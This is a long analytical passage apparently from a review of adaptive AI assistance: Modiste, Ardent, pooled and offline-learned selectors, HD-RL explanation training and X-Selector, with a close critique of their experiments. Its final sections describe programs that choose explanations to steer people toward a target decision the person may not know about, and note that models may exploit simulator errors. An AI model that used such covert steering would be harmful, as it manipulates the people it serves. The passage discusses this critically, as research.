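Modiste chooses among forms of support, which can include no support. In the experiments with real users, people worked alone, saw an AI's answer or, for images, saw how other people had labelled the picture. Explanations could also be an option, but Bhatt and colleagues didn't test any. Their results show how quickly a program can adapt to one person, but are weaker evidence on whether explanations are worth adapting.

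Let r(x, a) be the chance that this person gets case x wrong with support a. Modiste tries to minimise the person's average error rate:

loss = average over cases of r(x, a), where a is the support that the program shows for x

The loss is lowest when the program shows the support with the smallest r for each case. For a new user, r is unknown, so the program has to estimate it from that user's own answers.

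The more successful version of Modiste does this using similar cases. It places every image or question on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. For a new case, it finds the eight nearest cases the person has already answered and checks how often the person was wrong with each form of support. Suppose they answered three of the eight alone and got two wrong, three with the AI's answer and got none wrong, and two with other people's labels and got one wrong. The estimated error rates are 67%, 0% and 50%, so the program shows the AI's answer. It picks the form of support at random for the first 25 cases, and about 10% of the time after that.

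Two or three answers per option is very little evidence, but it can be enough when the options differ greatly. If someone is wrong 70% of the time with one option and 10% with another, three answers with each will identify the better one about 95% of the time, with ties broken by a coin flip. If the error rates are 25% and 20%, three answers with each will identify it only 55% of the time.

The other version uses LinUCB, the method from the Quizbowl experiment. LinUCB assumes that a person's error rate rises or falls steadily across the map. This assumption fails if, for example, the AI is reliable on two groups of images but not on a third group that lies between them. The nearest-neighbour version avoids this problem because it uses only what happened at nearby points on the map.

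The nearest-neighbour version's advantage over LinUCB depends on how the program describes the images. Bhatt and colleagues tried four descriptions of different sizes in a simulation where the lowest possible error rate was 10%. After 100 images, the error rate was between 15% and 18% with the nearest-neighbour version and between 13% and 31% with LinUCB. LinUCB could therefore do just as well with a suitable description, but it was riskier because its error rate varied more between descriptions.

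### Three expertise profiles

How much a selector can help depends on what Bhatt and colleagues call a person's expertise profile, the pattern of their error rates across types of case and forms of support. They distinguish three:

- **Invariant:** the person does about equally well with every form of support, so the choice makes no difference.
- **Strictly better:** one form of support is best for every type of case, so the program only has to find out which one.
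- **Varying:** the best support changes with the case, as when someone is good at mathematics but needs help with biology.

Switching support between cases can help only people whose best form of support varies from case to case. But someone who always does best with the same form can still gain from a personal choice if most people do best with a different one.

To simulate users with realistic profiles, Bhatt and colleagues recruited 20 people, ten for an image task and ten for exam questions. They varied the support at random, measured each person's error rates by type of animal or exam topic, and created simulated users with the same rates. The table shows how far each method was from the lowest possible error rate in the last 10 of 100 decisions, in percentage points:

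| Method | Images, strictly better | Images, varying | Exam, strictly better | Exam, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 9 | 50 | 18 | 22 |
| AI's answer every time | 22 | 35 | 18 | 12 |
| Other people's labels every time | 23 | 27 | – | – |
| Majority choice from ten learned selectors | 18 | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| Modiste with LinUCB | 17 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Modiste with nearest neighbours | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

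For invariant profiles, every method was within about a point of the best possible result. The nearest-neighbour version had the lowest error in the other columns, but its lead was statistically significant only for varying profiles.

These simulations probably exaggerate how much people differ. Each person gave 60 or 100 answers, or only seven or eight for each combination of topic and support. If a person were right 70% of the time with either of two forms of support, the measured error rates for the two could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance. In the simulation, that chance difference becomes a permanent trait that a selector can learn and exploit.

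### Modiste with real users

Bhatt and colleagues then tested Modiste on 80 people, who learned after every answer whether they and the support had been right. Thirty judged images, five in each of six conditions. The other 50 answered exam questions, ten in each of five conditions.

The images showed birds, cats, deer, frogs and horses. Bhatt and colleagues blurred and speckled all except the birds, so that people would need help with the rest. They made the simulated AI right about every deer and cat and wrong about everything else. The labels from other people were useful only for frogs and horses. On the last ten images, people using the nearest-neighbour version made fewer errors than people in any other condition (p < 0.001 for every comparison).

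The gain is clear, but the task was designed to produce it. The best choice was also nearly the same for everyone: no support for birds, the AI for deer and cats, and other people's labels for frogs and horses. The result is therefore good evidence that a program can learn to choose which support to show in each case within 100 decisions, but it does little to show that different people need different choices.

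Always showing both the labels and the AI's answer might have worked as well as choosing what to show for each decision. Except for frogs and horses, the labels were meant to be spread evenly across the animals, so they were obviously useless. People could have used the labels when they favoured one animal and the AI's answer when they didn't, and recognised the birds unaided. Bhatt and colleagues didn't test this combination.

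The program built its map using a neural network trained to recognise animals, which was right 89.5% of the time. In practice, a designer with such a network could make the task easy by showing people its answers.

In a more natural task, participants answered 60 multiple-choice exam questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model that OpenAI released in 2022. The model was right on 29% of the mathematics questions and 87–91% of those in the other subjects. People using either version of Modiste did better than people working alone (p < 0.01), but on average no better than people who always saw the model's answer. Results varied less from person to person with Modiste, especially with the nearest-neighbour version.

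Bhatt and colleagues also set up this experiment to give personal choice a good chance of helping. They lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, which they expected most people to manage alone, and favoured foreign policy questions that pilot participants had answered correctly. Modiste often learned to hide the model's answers to mathematics questions, but most people did better with the model overall.

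Hiding bad answers also helps less when people already ignore them. Participants knew each question's topic and saw how often the model was wrong. One wrote that they ignored the model on mathematics questions, where they could check the answer themselves, and relied on it heavily for everything else.

A small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Ten people answering ten questions each gives 100 answers per condition, so the margin of error on each condition's accuracy is about 9 percentage points either way.

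However, measuring only the last ten answers leaves out the correct answers lost while the selector is learning. With 25 random choices at the start, the nearest-neighbour version hid the model's answer on about 12 of the first 25 questions. If seeing the model's answers raises someone's accuracy by 20 percentage points, that person would get about 2.5 fewer questions right. A selector that was then 5 points better than always showing the model's answer would recover only 1.75 of those over the remaining 35 questions.

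More options make learning slower. When Bhatt and colleagues simulated the image task with five forms of support, the error rate with the nearest-neighbour version was 19% after 50 decisions, 14% after 100 and 11% after 250, which is more decisions than most people would make in one sitting.

### How Ardent learns what persuades someone

Ardent chooses among explanations. The person gives their own answer and then sees the AI's. If the two answers differ, Ardent shows explanations one at a time until the person is ready to give a final answer. It has to decide which explanation to show first, because the person may give that answer before seeing the others.

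Chan and colleagues assume that people weigh explanations as evidence. Before seeing any, the person has a belief b(a) in each possible answer a, and the beliefs add up to 1. Each explanation e then changes them:

new b(a) = b(a) × q(e, a) / sum of b(a′) × q(e, a′) over all answers a′

Here q(e, a) is how likely the person thinks they are to see explanation e if a is the right answer. It can also depend on the type of case. Only the ratios between the q values matter.

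Suppose someone is evenly split between two answers and sees an explanation that seems ten times more likely if the AI's answer is right than if it is wrong. Their belief in the AI's answer becomes (0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 10/11, or 91%. A person who gave the AI's answer a 10% chance would move to 53% after the same explanation. If the evenly split person then sees a second explanation that seems twice as likely if the AI is wrong, their belief falls from 91% to 83%.

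The model multiplies the effects of the explanations together, so their order matters only because people stop before reading them all. Someone who reads every explanation ends up with the same belief in any order.

Ardent has to estimate the q values without being able to observe people's beliefs. It gets only the final answer, which may follow several explanations. It therefore keeps many guesses about the q values and weights each by how well it fits the person's answers so far.

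Ardent uses Thompson sampling to choose among these guesses. It draws one at random, with better-supported guesses more likely to be drawn. It then shows the explanations in order, starting with the one that would be most persuasive for the AI's answer if that guess were true. The random draw replaces LinUCB's uncertainty bonus. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike and the order changes less.

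For example, Ardent might start with two equally weighted guesses. One is that similar training images are ten times likelier if the AI is right, and the other is that they make no difference. A person who thinks the AI is equally likely to be right or wrong sees the images and accepts its answer. The chance of acceptance was 91% under the first guess and 50% under the second, so the first guess's weight rises to 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.50) = 65%. If the person had rejected the answer, that weight would have fallen to 15%. Ardent also makes small random changes to its guesses, so it isn't limited to the ones it started with. In a simulation, it needed about 1,000 guesses to beat a random order reliably.

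Chan and colleagues also simulated a doctor treating two kinds of patient. The doctor was right about 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second, and one of two explanations could persuade them to give the second kind the right treatment. Accuracy on the second kind was 75% with random explanations and rose from that level to 95% as Ardent learned. The simulation assumed that no explanation could make the wrong treatment more convincing, so persuading the doctor could only help. That assumption needs testing with real people.

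### The test of Ardent

Chan and colleagues recruited 32 volunteers from their university to identify the main object in small, blurry pictures. Five types of explanation were available. Two highlighted the parts of the picture that influenced the AI, two showed similar training images, and one covered just enough of the picture to change the AI's answer. One group saw these in Ardent's order, and another in random order. In a third group, each person saw only the type they had picked as their favourite from an example at the start.

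| Condition | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 50.0% |
| People's first answers, all groups | 72.5% (± 6.2) |
| Favourite explanation | 75.7% (± 4.0) |
| Random order | 76.1% (± 3.8) |
| Ardent's order | 83.4% (± 5.0) |

Ardent's lead over the other groups was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Its users also viewed 31.4% fewer explanations, which saves reading time and computation. This may mean that the first explanations were more useful, though people in the random group also viewed fewer as the session went on, probably because they were tired.

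It is surprising that Ardent improved accuracy, because it is rewarded when people agree with the AI. The AI was right about only half of these pictures, so a perfectly persuasive program would have reduced people's accuracy from 72.5% to 50%. The people using Ardent must have accepted correct advice much more often than incorrect advice.

The explanations may have made this possible. They showed something about how the AI had processed the picture, and none could be composed just to defend the AI's answer. In an illustration of the display, a participant thinks a picture shows a ginger cat, but the AI says it is a frog. The most similar training image is a frog, which persuades the participant that the AI might be right. If the training image had looked nothing like the picture, it could have exposed a mistake by the AI. People may therefore find similar training images persuasive mainly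 when the AI is right. If so, a program that looks for persuasive explanations will also find helpful ones. Checking this would require knowing how often each group accepted right and wrong advice, but Chan and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

The groups were also small, with about 11 people in each if the split was even. Chan and colleagues pooled everyone's first answers to estimate how well people do alone, so we can't tell whether the Ardent group was better from the start. Comparing each person's first and final answers would have removed most of that doubt.

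It is also unclear whether the order had to be personal, because nobody saw a fixed order chosen from other people's results, such as showing everyone similar images first. The favourite group doesn't provide this comparison because its members could see only one type of explanation.

The choice of pictures also matters. Chan and colleagues picked 70 from a test set of 10,000, favouring those that people or neural networks often get wrong. This created many disagreements, which Ardent learns from. If a person and an AI disagreed on one case in 20, it would take 800 cases to produce 40 disagreements, far more than a new user would get through in an hour.

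### Using other people's data

Both programs can start from scratch with each person, so they don't use data from earlier users. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compares this with complete pooling, in which a program learns one selector from everybody's data. The paper studies phone apps that decide when to suggest a walk. Learning separately for each person is slow when data is scarce, while complete pooling is fast but can work badly for unusual people.

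Their solution is partial pooling, which treats each person as the average user plus a personal deviation. For the difference between two displays, it amounts to:

estimate for this person = w × this person's result + (1 − w) × everyone's average

w = v / (v + s)

Here v is the variance due to true differences between people, and s is the variance in this person's result due to chance. Suppose people are right about 75% of the time and, on average, do 4 percentage points better with highlights than with a list of alternatives. One person has made 60 decisions, half with each display, and done 8 points worse with highlights. The standard deviation of that result due to chance is about 11 points. If people truly differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, w is about 1/6, and the estimate is (−8 + 5 × 4) / 6 = 2 points in favour of highlights. A program that used only this person's decisions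 would have switched to alternatives, probably wrongly.

If people differed by 20 points instead, w would be 0.76, and switching would be right. The program estimates these variances as data comes in, so it pools less when people differ a lot. In simulations based on real app data, Tomkins and colleagues found that the program lost 26% less reward to poor choices than existing methods did.

The largest comparison of pooled and personal choice comes from online tutoring. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) studied a system that shows a hint, a paragraph of text or some other help when a student gets a science question wrong. The system learned which help worked best for each question and showed that help to every student. In a live test in biology, students' second attempts were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 58.5%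 when the help was chosen at random.

Across 1,175 biology questions, choosing the best help for each question also had a higher estimated success rate (67.3%) than always showing a paragraph (61.5%), the type of help the program chose most often.

Schmucker and colleagues found that choosing help for each student added almost nothing over giving everyone the best common choice. They used data from 420,000 students to test whether some would do better with a different choice, given their ability, response times and earlier results. Choosing by student significantly improved second attempts for only three of about 7,500 hints and other types of help. The effects of some types of help did vary between students, but seldom by enough for a personal choice to help measurably.

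The tests covered one hint at a time, so they could have missed small gains, and most of the questions only required students to recall facts. The system also had hundreds of students' answers for each hint on each question, whereas a selector for medical scans would have to generalise from similar scans because each one is new. Still, the study suggests that a designer should learn from everyone's data which explanation suits each type of case before trying to learn it for each person.

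Another approach is to train a program on many people so that it can adapt to a new person from a few examples. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) does this for a program that decides whether a person or an AI should handle a case. The program receives a small set of the new person's past decisions, along with the right answers, and can give more weight to decisions on cases like the current one. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) extends the idea to people with very few recorded decisions. The same method could predict how well a new user would do with each explanation, but neither paper tested this.

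A simpler way is to sort new users into groups. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, gave people logic puzzles about treating sick aliens. Early on, the program included two easy puzzles with deliberately wrong AI advice. In a first experiment with 147 people, responses to these two puzzles predicted with 92% accuracy whether someone would be in the half that overrelied more. Adding response times and personality scores didn't improve the prediction.

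In a second experiment with 526 people, the program used the two puzzles to choose between two rules that Swaroop and colleagues had learned from earlier users' data. The rule for overreliers hid the AI's advice and explanation when the AI was uncertain. The rule for everyone else always showed them, usually before the person had answered. Overreliers scored 3 points above the AI with their own rule and 3 points below the AI when they always saw the advice first. Other users did about equally well under every rule, and there was no significant gain overall.

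The gain for overreliers is also larger than a real program could achieve, because the experiment counted the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong. Hiding uncertain advice therefore removed all the wrong advice and none of the right advice.

Sorting people may not have been necessary. For comparison, some people got the rule meant for the other group. Those who didn't overrely scored 8 points above the AI with the overreliers' rule and 5 points above it with their own. That difference isn't significant, but they were about 11 seconds faster per puzzle. Giving everyone the overreliers' rule would have put the average score about 6 points above the AI, compared with 4 for the personalised version.

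The experiment also showed that displays can change people's behavior, which is a problem for any program that learns about people as they work. Among people who didn't overrely at first, those who then saw a random mix of displays accepted wrong advice 18% of the time, compared with 41% for those who got the rule chosen for them. Swaroop and colleagues think that people form habits from the displays they see early on and rarely revise them. Neither Modiste nor the Quizbowl selector allows for such changes, and Modiste's 25 random choices at the start could alter the habits it is meant to measure.

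## Learning the choice from recorded decisions

A selector that learns during use makes its early mistakes on real decisions. Alternatively, a designer can show people a variety of displays, record the situation, display and result for each decision, and fit a selector to these records before deploying it. Researchers can then inspect what the selector would do before anyone depends on it. They can also fit a user model to the same records and use it to evaluate explanations that nobody has seen yet.

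### Why the recorded choices should be random

Records from ordinary use are easy to get but can be badly misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors can open an explanation whenever they like, and do so for 10% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones:

| | Correct without the explanation | Correct with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% of 900 | 92% of 100 |
| Hard cases | 50% of 200 | 60% of 800 |
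| All cases | 82.7% of 1,100 | 63.6% of 900 |

The explanation helps with both easy and hard cases, yet overall it seems to lower accuracy by 19 points, because doctors open it mainly when they are struggling. A program fitted to the bottom row would learn to hide the explanation. If the records include difficulty, the designer can compare accuracy with and without the explanation separately for easy and hard cases. But doctors often sense that a case is difficult without anyone recording it. Choosing the display at random solves this, because hard cases are then about equally common with and without the explanation.

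The records also have to include every option in every kind of situation. If a hospital never showed highlights when the AI was unsure, no one can learn from its records how well highlights would work in those cases. A program may still estimate this by extrapolating from cases where the AI was confident, but nothing in the data supports the estimate.

Random choices have another advantage, which is that a designer can estimate how well a new rule would work without running it. This is called off-policy evaluation. A common version uses only the decisions in which the random display happened to be the one the new rule would have chosen:

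estimated accuracy = average over all recorded decisions of [m × c / p]

Here m is 1 if the display matches the rule's choice and 0 if it doesn't, c is 1 if the person decided correctly and 0 if not, and p is the probability with which the program had picked that display. Suppose the records contain 4,000 decisions, and for each one the program picked one of four displays at random, with equal probability. About 1,000 will match the new rule. If people got 760 of those right, the estimate is 760 × 4 / 4,000 = 76%.

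When a display was rare, each match gets a large weight, so with p = 1%, one lucky decision counts as 100. The method also assumes that a display affects only the decision it accompanies, so it can give wrong results if people change how they use the AI.

### Recording decisions about exercise plans

Buçinca and colleagues used recorded decisions in the exercise study. Participants chose between two exercise plans for a fictional person, with either no help, an explanation alone, the AI's answer with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers wrote 44 descriptions of these people, and one plan was better for each person because of its intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety. When the simulated AI recommended the wrong plan, its explanation gave a true but unhelpful reason. For example, the reason given to someone who wanted to become more flexible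 might be that running would make them work as hard as they could.

The researchers had 142 people answer 33 questions each, 24 of which could come with help. These 24 questions formed two blocks, with three topics in each. For each topic, the program picked a type of help at random and kept it for the whole block, though it picked "no help" less often than the other options. This let the researchers trace later skill back to one type of help. Because each random choice covered several questions, the study produced 3,408 decisions but only 852 random choices.

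The program described each situation with five variables:

- The person's need for cognition, a personality trait that measures how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Four survey questions sorted people into a low and a high group.
- Which of the four topics made one plan better than the other.
- Whether the AI's answer was right.
- Whether the person had been right on more or less than 60% of earlier questions about that topic.
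- Whether the person had done well on three questions without help at the start.

Four topics and four two-way splits give 64 situations, or states. With four types of help, the program had to estimate 256 values. It did this with Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning, which is learning to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. For each recorded decision, it updated the value Q of giving help a in state s:

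new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

The reward r is the mix of current accuracy and later skill described earlier, α sets how far one result moves the value, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If the current value is 0.60, α is 0.1 and γ is 0, a correct answer with a reward of 1 moves the value to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. The program went through the records 200 times, and the resulting selector picks the type of help with the highest value in each state.

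To maximise accuracy, the researchers counted only the current answer and set γ to 0. Each value then approximates the share of correct decisions in that state with that help. To maximise skill, they counted only the later test result and set γ to 0.99.

In a revised version called *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue that reinforcement learning suits this problem better than a bandit because it can account for how help changes the user over time. That may be true of the selector for skill, but the selector for accuracy doesn't account for later effects on the user, so a simple table of averages would have led to much the same choices.

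The table also has little data per entry. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the assisted questions, so the 128 entries for wrong advice are based on about 850 decisions, or fewer than seven each on average. A percentage based on seven decisions has a margin of error of more than 35 percentage points either way. Patterns that hold across many entries are therefore more believable than any single entry.

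The researchers found one such pattern in the accuracy selector. When the AI was wrong, the selector usually gave no help to people with a high need for cognition but often showed the button to people with a low need. This may be because, in the recorded decisions, the high group clicked the button 52% of the time and the low group only 21%, so showing the button to the low group was close to giving them no help.

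To check whether need for cognition affected the selectors' choices, Buçinca and colleagues shuffled people between the two groups 1,000 times and refitted the selectors each time. Only 0.2% of the shuffles produced as large a difference between the groups' selectors as the real data when the goal was skill, compared with 10% when the goal was accuracy. The trait therefore seems to matter for teaching people, but there is little evidence that it matters for getting the current decision right.

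### Selecting for accuracy and selecting for skill

The researchers then tested the finished selectors on new people:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| Questions with possible help | 21 | 15 |
| Unaided questions before and after | 6 and 6 | 9 and 9 |
| AI's accuracy | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Selectors | Accuracy, skill | Accuracy, skill, both combined |
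| Comparisons | Answer and explanation every time | Answer and explanation every time, explanation alone every time, random help |

In the first experiment, people using the accuracy selector made more correct decisions than people who always saw the AI's answer and explanation, whether their need for cognition was low (p = .01) or high (p = .0003). In the second, the accuracy selector outperformed all three comparisons and the skill selector in both groups.

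It also produced complementary performance, though not consistently. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition reached 75%, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. In the second, people with a low need for cognition beat the AI instead, with 77% against 73%.

Selecting for skill was much less successful. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition did better on the final unaided questions after using the skill selector than after using the accuracy selector (p = .02), but no better than people who had always seen the answer and explanation. People with a high need for cognition learned about equally well in every condition. In the second experiment, learning did not differ significantly overall between the six conditions. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that the skill selector would do at least as well as the fixed displays, so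 they count these ties as support, but a tie also gives designers a reason to use the simpler display.

They suggest several reasons for the weak result. The second experiment had fewer assisted questions, which left less opportunity to learn. The explanations taught facts about exercise, but not how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences. And researchers know of few types of help that reliably teach people anything, so the selector had little to choose from.

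The two goals can also conflict within a single display. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they always saw the explanation alone than when they also saw the answer (p = .04), but they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong (p = .04). The explanations for wrong answers were still true, so people could learn from them even if the explanations led them towards the wrong plan. The combined selector, which weighted accuracy and skill equally, did not differ significantly from the accuracy selector on accuracy or from the skill selector on learning.

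### What the accuracy selector knew

According to a news article from Harvard's engineering school, the program takes account of how confident the AI is. In the experiments, this "confidence" was whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic but say it kept the experiment simple. However, it undermines the main result. There were only two plans, so a program with this information could have recommended the other plan whenever the AI was wrong and been right every time.

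The topic variable has a similar problem. It records which factor makes one plan better than the other, and a real program would have this information only if it had already worked out much of the answer.

An invented example shows how much the gain can depend on this knowledge. Suppose the AI is right on 5 of every 7 questions and people alone are right 60% of the time. With the AI's answer and explanation, they are right 85% of the time when the AI is right and 35% when it is wrong:

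| Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always show the answer and explanation | 70.7% |
| Hide them whenever the AI is wrong | 77.9% |
| Hide them when a warning signal appears | 70.4% |

The warning signal in the last row appears on 70% of the AI's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. The signal is useful by most standards, but the whole gain from selection disappears because right answers are more common and hiding them makes decisions worse. A selector fitted to such a signal might learn to ignore it and always show the answer.

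The experiments also didn't test the obvious written rule of showing the answer and explanation when the AI is right and nothing when it is wrong. The accuracy selector was close to this rule, so we don't know whether the other four variables added anything. The results show that using recorded decisions to learn which help to show can work when the program has excellent information about the case, but a designer can't expect the same gain from an ordinary confidence score.

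### When people stop behaving as they did in the records

The two rules that Swaroop and colleagues tested in their alien puzzles also came from recorded decisions, collected for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. The researchers used data from people who had seen a mixture of displays. There were only eight situations (overrelier or not, AI certain or uncertain, puzzle easy or hard) and three kinds of help, so each average was based on more data than in the exercise study.

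For each situation, they chose the kind of help that led to significantly higher accuracy, or the faster kind if accuracy was similar. Where the best choice was unclear, they tested candidate rules on the recorded decisions. For each earlier participant, they drew puzzles at random, used the rule to choose the help for each puzzle, and picked one of that person's recorded results with that help in that situation. They then averaged the results over all participants to estimate the rule's accuracy.

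According to the records, people who didn't rely too much on the AI could benefit from its advice even when it was wrong. They could quickly check the advice against the puzzle, reject it and use the work they had already done to find the right answer. Under the rule for this group, they therefore still saw advice when the AI was uncertain.

But this habit of checking seems to come from the mixture of displays. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, everyone saw a random mixture for ten minutes. Afterwards, people who didn't overrely accepted wrong advice only 22% of the time, whichever rule they got. The 41% mentioned earlier comes from the second experiment, where the program switched to the personalised rule after about six minutes. Some participants had learned to check the advice, but others accepted or ignored it without checking.

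This is a problem for the whole approach because random displays, which are needed for a fair comparison, can also teach people habits that they won't develop with the finished selector. The estimate from the records then describes people whose habits differ from those of the selector's users. The evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of one task, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

A designer could guard against it by testing the selector on a small group and refitting it on their recorded decisions. The program could also treat the displays a person has already seen as part of the situation. Reinforcement learning that looks beyond the current decision could be useful here, although Swaroop and colleagues warn that such a model may be hard to learn from noisy human data.

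### Training a language model to write explanations

A program can also learn from recorded decisions to write new explanations instead of picking from a list. Shu and colleagues did this with HD-RL, which rewards a language model for explanations that a user model predicts will help people spot AI-written text.

The researchers started with 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and wrote a new one from the summary, which gave equal numbers of human and AI texts. For the 2,712 texts used to collect decisions, three language models wrote explanations such as "Look for em dashes." The researchers kept the two least similar explanations for each text, to record how people reacted to different hints about the same text.

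The website prioritised the combinations of text and explanation with the fewest decisions so far, and each received about four. Across the 21,263 decisions, the volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI texts. The records were still useful, because a program can learn from explanations that mislead people as well as from those that help.

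Shu and colleagues call their user model a decision simulator. To build it, they fed each text and explanation into Qwen 3.6, an open language model, and took the 5,120 numbers that represent this input in the model's last layer. They then trained five small neural networks to use these numbers to predict whether people would answer "AI" or "human". The simulator averages the five predictions.

Without the explanation, the simulator's accuracy on new texts fell from 71.0% to 60.8%, hardly better than always predicting "human". So the volunteers' answers seem to have depended far more on the explanation than on the text.

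Shu and colleagues compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, the score from predicting the majority answer for each combination in the records. This ceiling is less informative than it looks, because with four decisions per combination, the majority would match 69% of the answers even if everyone had flipped a coin. Given this, 71.0% on new texts is surprisingly high and needs checking on fresh decisions.

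For the training itself, another copy of Qwen 3.6 wrote the explanations, eight for each text, and each earned the logarithmic reward described earlier. The training method then compared each explanation with the other seven:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

If the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.20, an explanation with a reward of 0.70 has an advantage of 1.5, and the model becomes more likely to write similar ones. Small penalties discouraged long explanations and kept the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. That matters because a model trained so heavily against a simulator may learn to write explanations that earn high rewards because of the simulator's mistakes but don't help real people.

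### The trial with 693 people

The final test therefore used real people and 678 new texts. Each of the 693 participants saw explanations from a model trained in one of four ways. The percentages are statistical estimates that adjust for differences between people and between texts:

| What the training rewarded | People | All texts | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by simulated people (HD-RL) | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
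| The same, with the simulator trained on a language model's decisions | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own correct answers | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

HD-RL's lead over each of the other methods was significant (p ≤ .001). Most of this lead came from the AI texts. On human texts, its lead over the next best method was not significant (p = .11).

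Equal random assignment would almost never produce groups as uneven as 230 and 119 participants. Perhaps the program assigned people with unequal probabilities, or more people in some groups left before making a decision. If people left because the explanations annoyed them, those who stayed may not be comparable across groups. Still, participants made similar numbers of decisions in each group, and the lead of more than 8 points is large.

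### Why simulated decisions were a poorer guide

The second method in the table replaces the volunteers with Qwen 3.6 to test whether researchers can avoid collecting human decisions. The model made 21,263 decisions with the same kinds of texts and explanations. The rest of the method was the same as HD-RL, but people who read the resulting explanations were 8.6 points less accurate.

The language model was a poor substitute because it was too good at the task, answering correctly 76.4% of the time compared with 51.3% for the volunteers. Shu and colleagues think it had already learned many signs of AI writing. If so, it could often answer correctly regardless of the explanation, so its decisions show little about which explanations people need.

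The volunteers were much easier to mislead. Many explanations of AI texts pointed to features that sound human, such as informal language or strong feelings. Volunteers recognised 37.3% of the AI texts when the explanation focused on features associated with people, and 65.3% when it focused on features associated with AI. This is a correlation, and some texts may lend themselves to one kind of explanation. Even so, a simulator trained on the volunteers' decisions could learn to avoid the misleading kind.

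A simulator trained on the language model's decisions predicted them very accurately, but it failed because the language model was the wrong user to learn from. Buçinca and colleagues had avoided simulation for a similar reason. Researchers once assumed that explanations would help people rely on AI appropriately, and a simulated user built on that assumption would have led to bad selectors.

Better simulations may be possible, though. Qwen was told only to decide whether an AI or a human had written the text. It wasn't told to imitate an ordinary reader or given examples of people's mistakes. The result shows that a capable model's own decisions are a bad substitute for people's, but a model trained to make human errors might do better.

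*ComplLLM* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to pick out information that an existing recommendation has missed. Its explanations are valuable to the extent that this information could improve the decision. This resembles the human-complementary value from the earlier section on estimating gains. The tests covered medical diagnosis, content moderation and reviews of scientific papers, and included a decision study with people. A designer would ideally want both this approach and HD-RL, which addresses how people react to what they read, because useful information doesn't help if people misread it.

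### What the HD-RL trial left out

All four groups in the trial saw explanations, as did the volunteers who scored 51.3%, so we don't know how well people would have done without any. On AI texts, people in the three comparison groups did slightly worse than chance, which suggests that their explanations may have misled them. If people would have been right 58% of the time without explanations, for instance, HD-RL would have added about 6 points, and the rest of its lead would come from avoiding explanations that made people less accurate.

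No group saw the AI's verdict either, although the explanations may have conveyed it. "Look for grammatical awkwardness" suggests a human writer, and "look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI. Rewarding a model for correct decisions encourages such hints. People may have become more accurate by inferring the AI's verdict, without getting better at judging the text.

Showing the volunteers only Qwen's verdict might have worked better than showing them HD-RL's explanations. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time when it stood in for the volunteers, and 85.7% after training on its own answers. People who followed such verdicts 80% of the time, without being able to tell right ones from wrong, would be right on about 66% to 71% of the texts. That is less accurate than Qwen alone, but more accurate than the volunteers were with HD-RL's explanations (63.7%).

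## Explanations chosen to move people towards a given decision

HD-RL rewards a language model when people are likely to decide correctly. Other programs choose a target decision first, then select the explanation most likely to lead the person to it. If the target is a good decision, people who follow it will do well. But the same method also works when the target is bad, and the person may not know that the program has a target.

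### How X-Selector chooses

Fukuchi and Yamada tested X-Selector in a stock-trading game. Players started with 3 million yen and traded one company's shares over 60 simulated days. Each day they looked at a price chart, entered a first order, and saw an AI model's forecast. The forecast gave the probability that the price over the next five business days would be more than 2% higher, more than 2% lower, or in between. The program could add a heatmap and two written sentences for each outcome. Players then entered their final order.

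X-Selector has two parts. A user model predicts the final order from the explanations on the screen, the day, the forecast, the player's first order and their profit or loss so far. Separately, a trading program works out which order the player should place. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward. For each of the 512 possible combinations of explanations, X-Selector calculates:

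gap = | order the user model expects with these explanations − order the trading program recommends |

It then shows the combination with the smallest gap. The expected order is:

expected order = first order + chance that the player changes it × predicted change

Suppose a player's first order is to buy 100 shares, and the trading program recommends 300. With one combination of explanations, the user model predicts a 50% chance that the player will add 200 shares, so the expected order is 200 and the gap from the recommendation is 100. With another, the chance is 80%, so the expected order is 260 and the gap is 40. X-Selector shows the second combination. The formula does not take into account whether buying 300 shares is a good idea or whether the explanations represent the evidence fairly.

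The user model was only moderately accurate. On data held back from training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with what players did. It was also trained on data from people trading on the same simulated days, with the date as an input, so it could learn how people reacted to each day. A program for real traders would have no records of how people react to tomorrow's prices.

### The trading experiments

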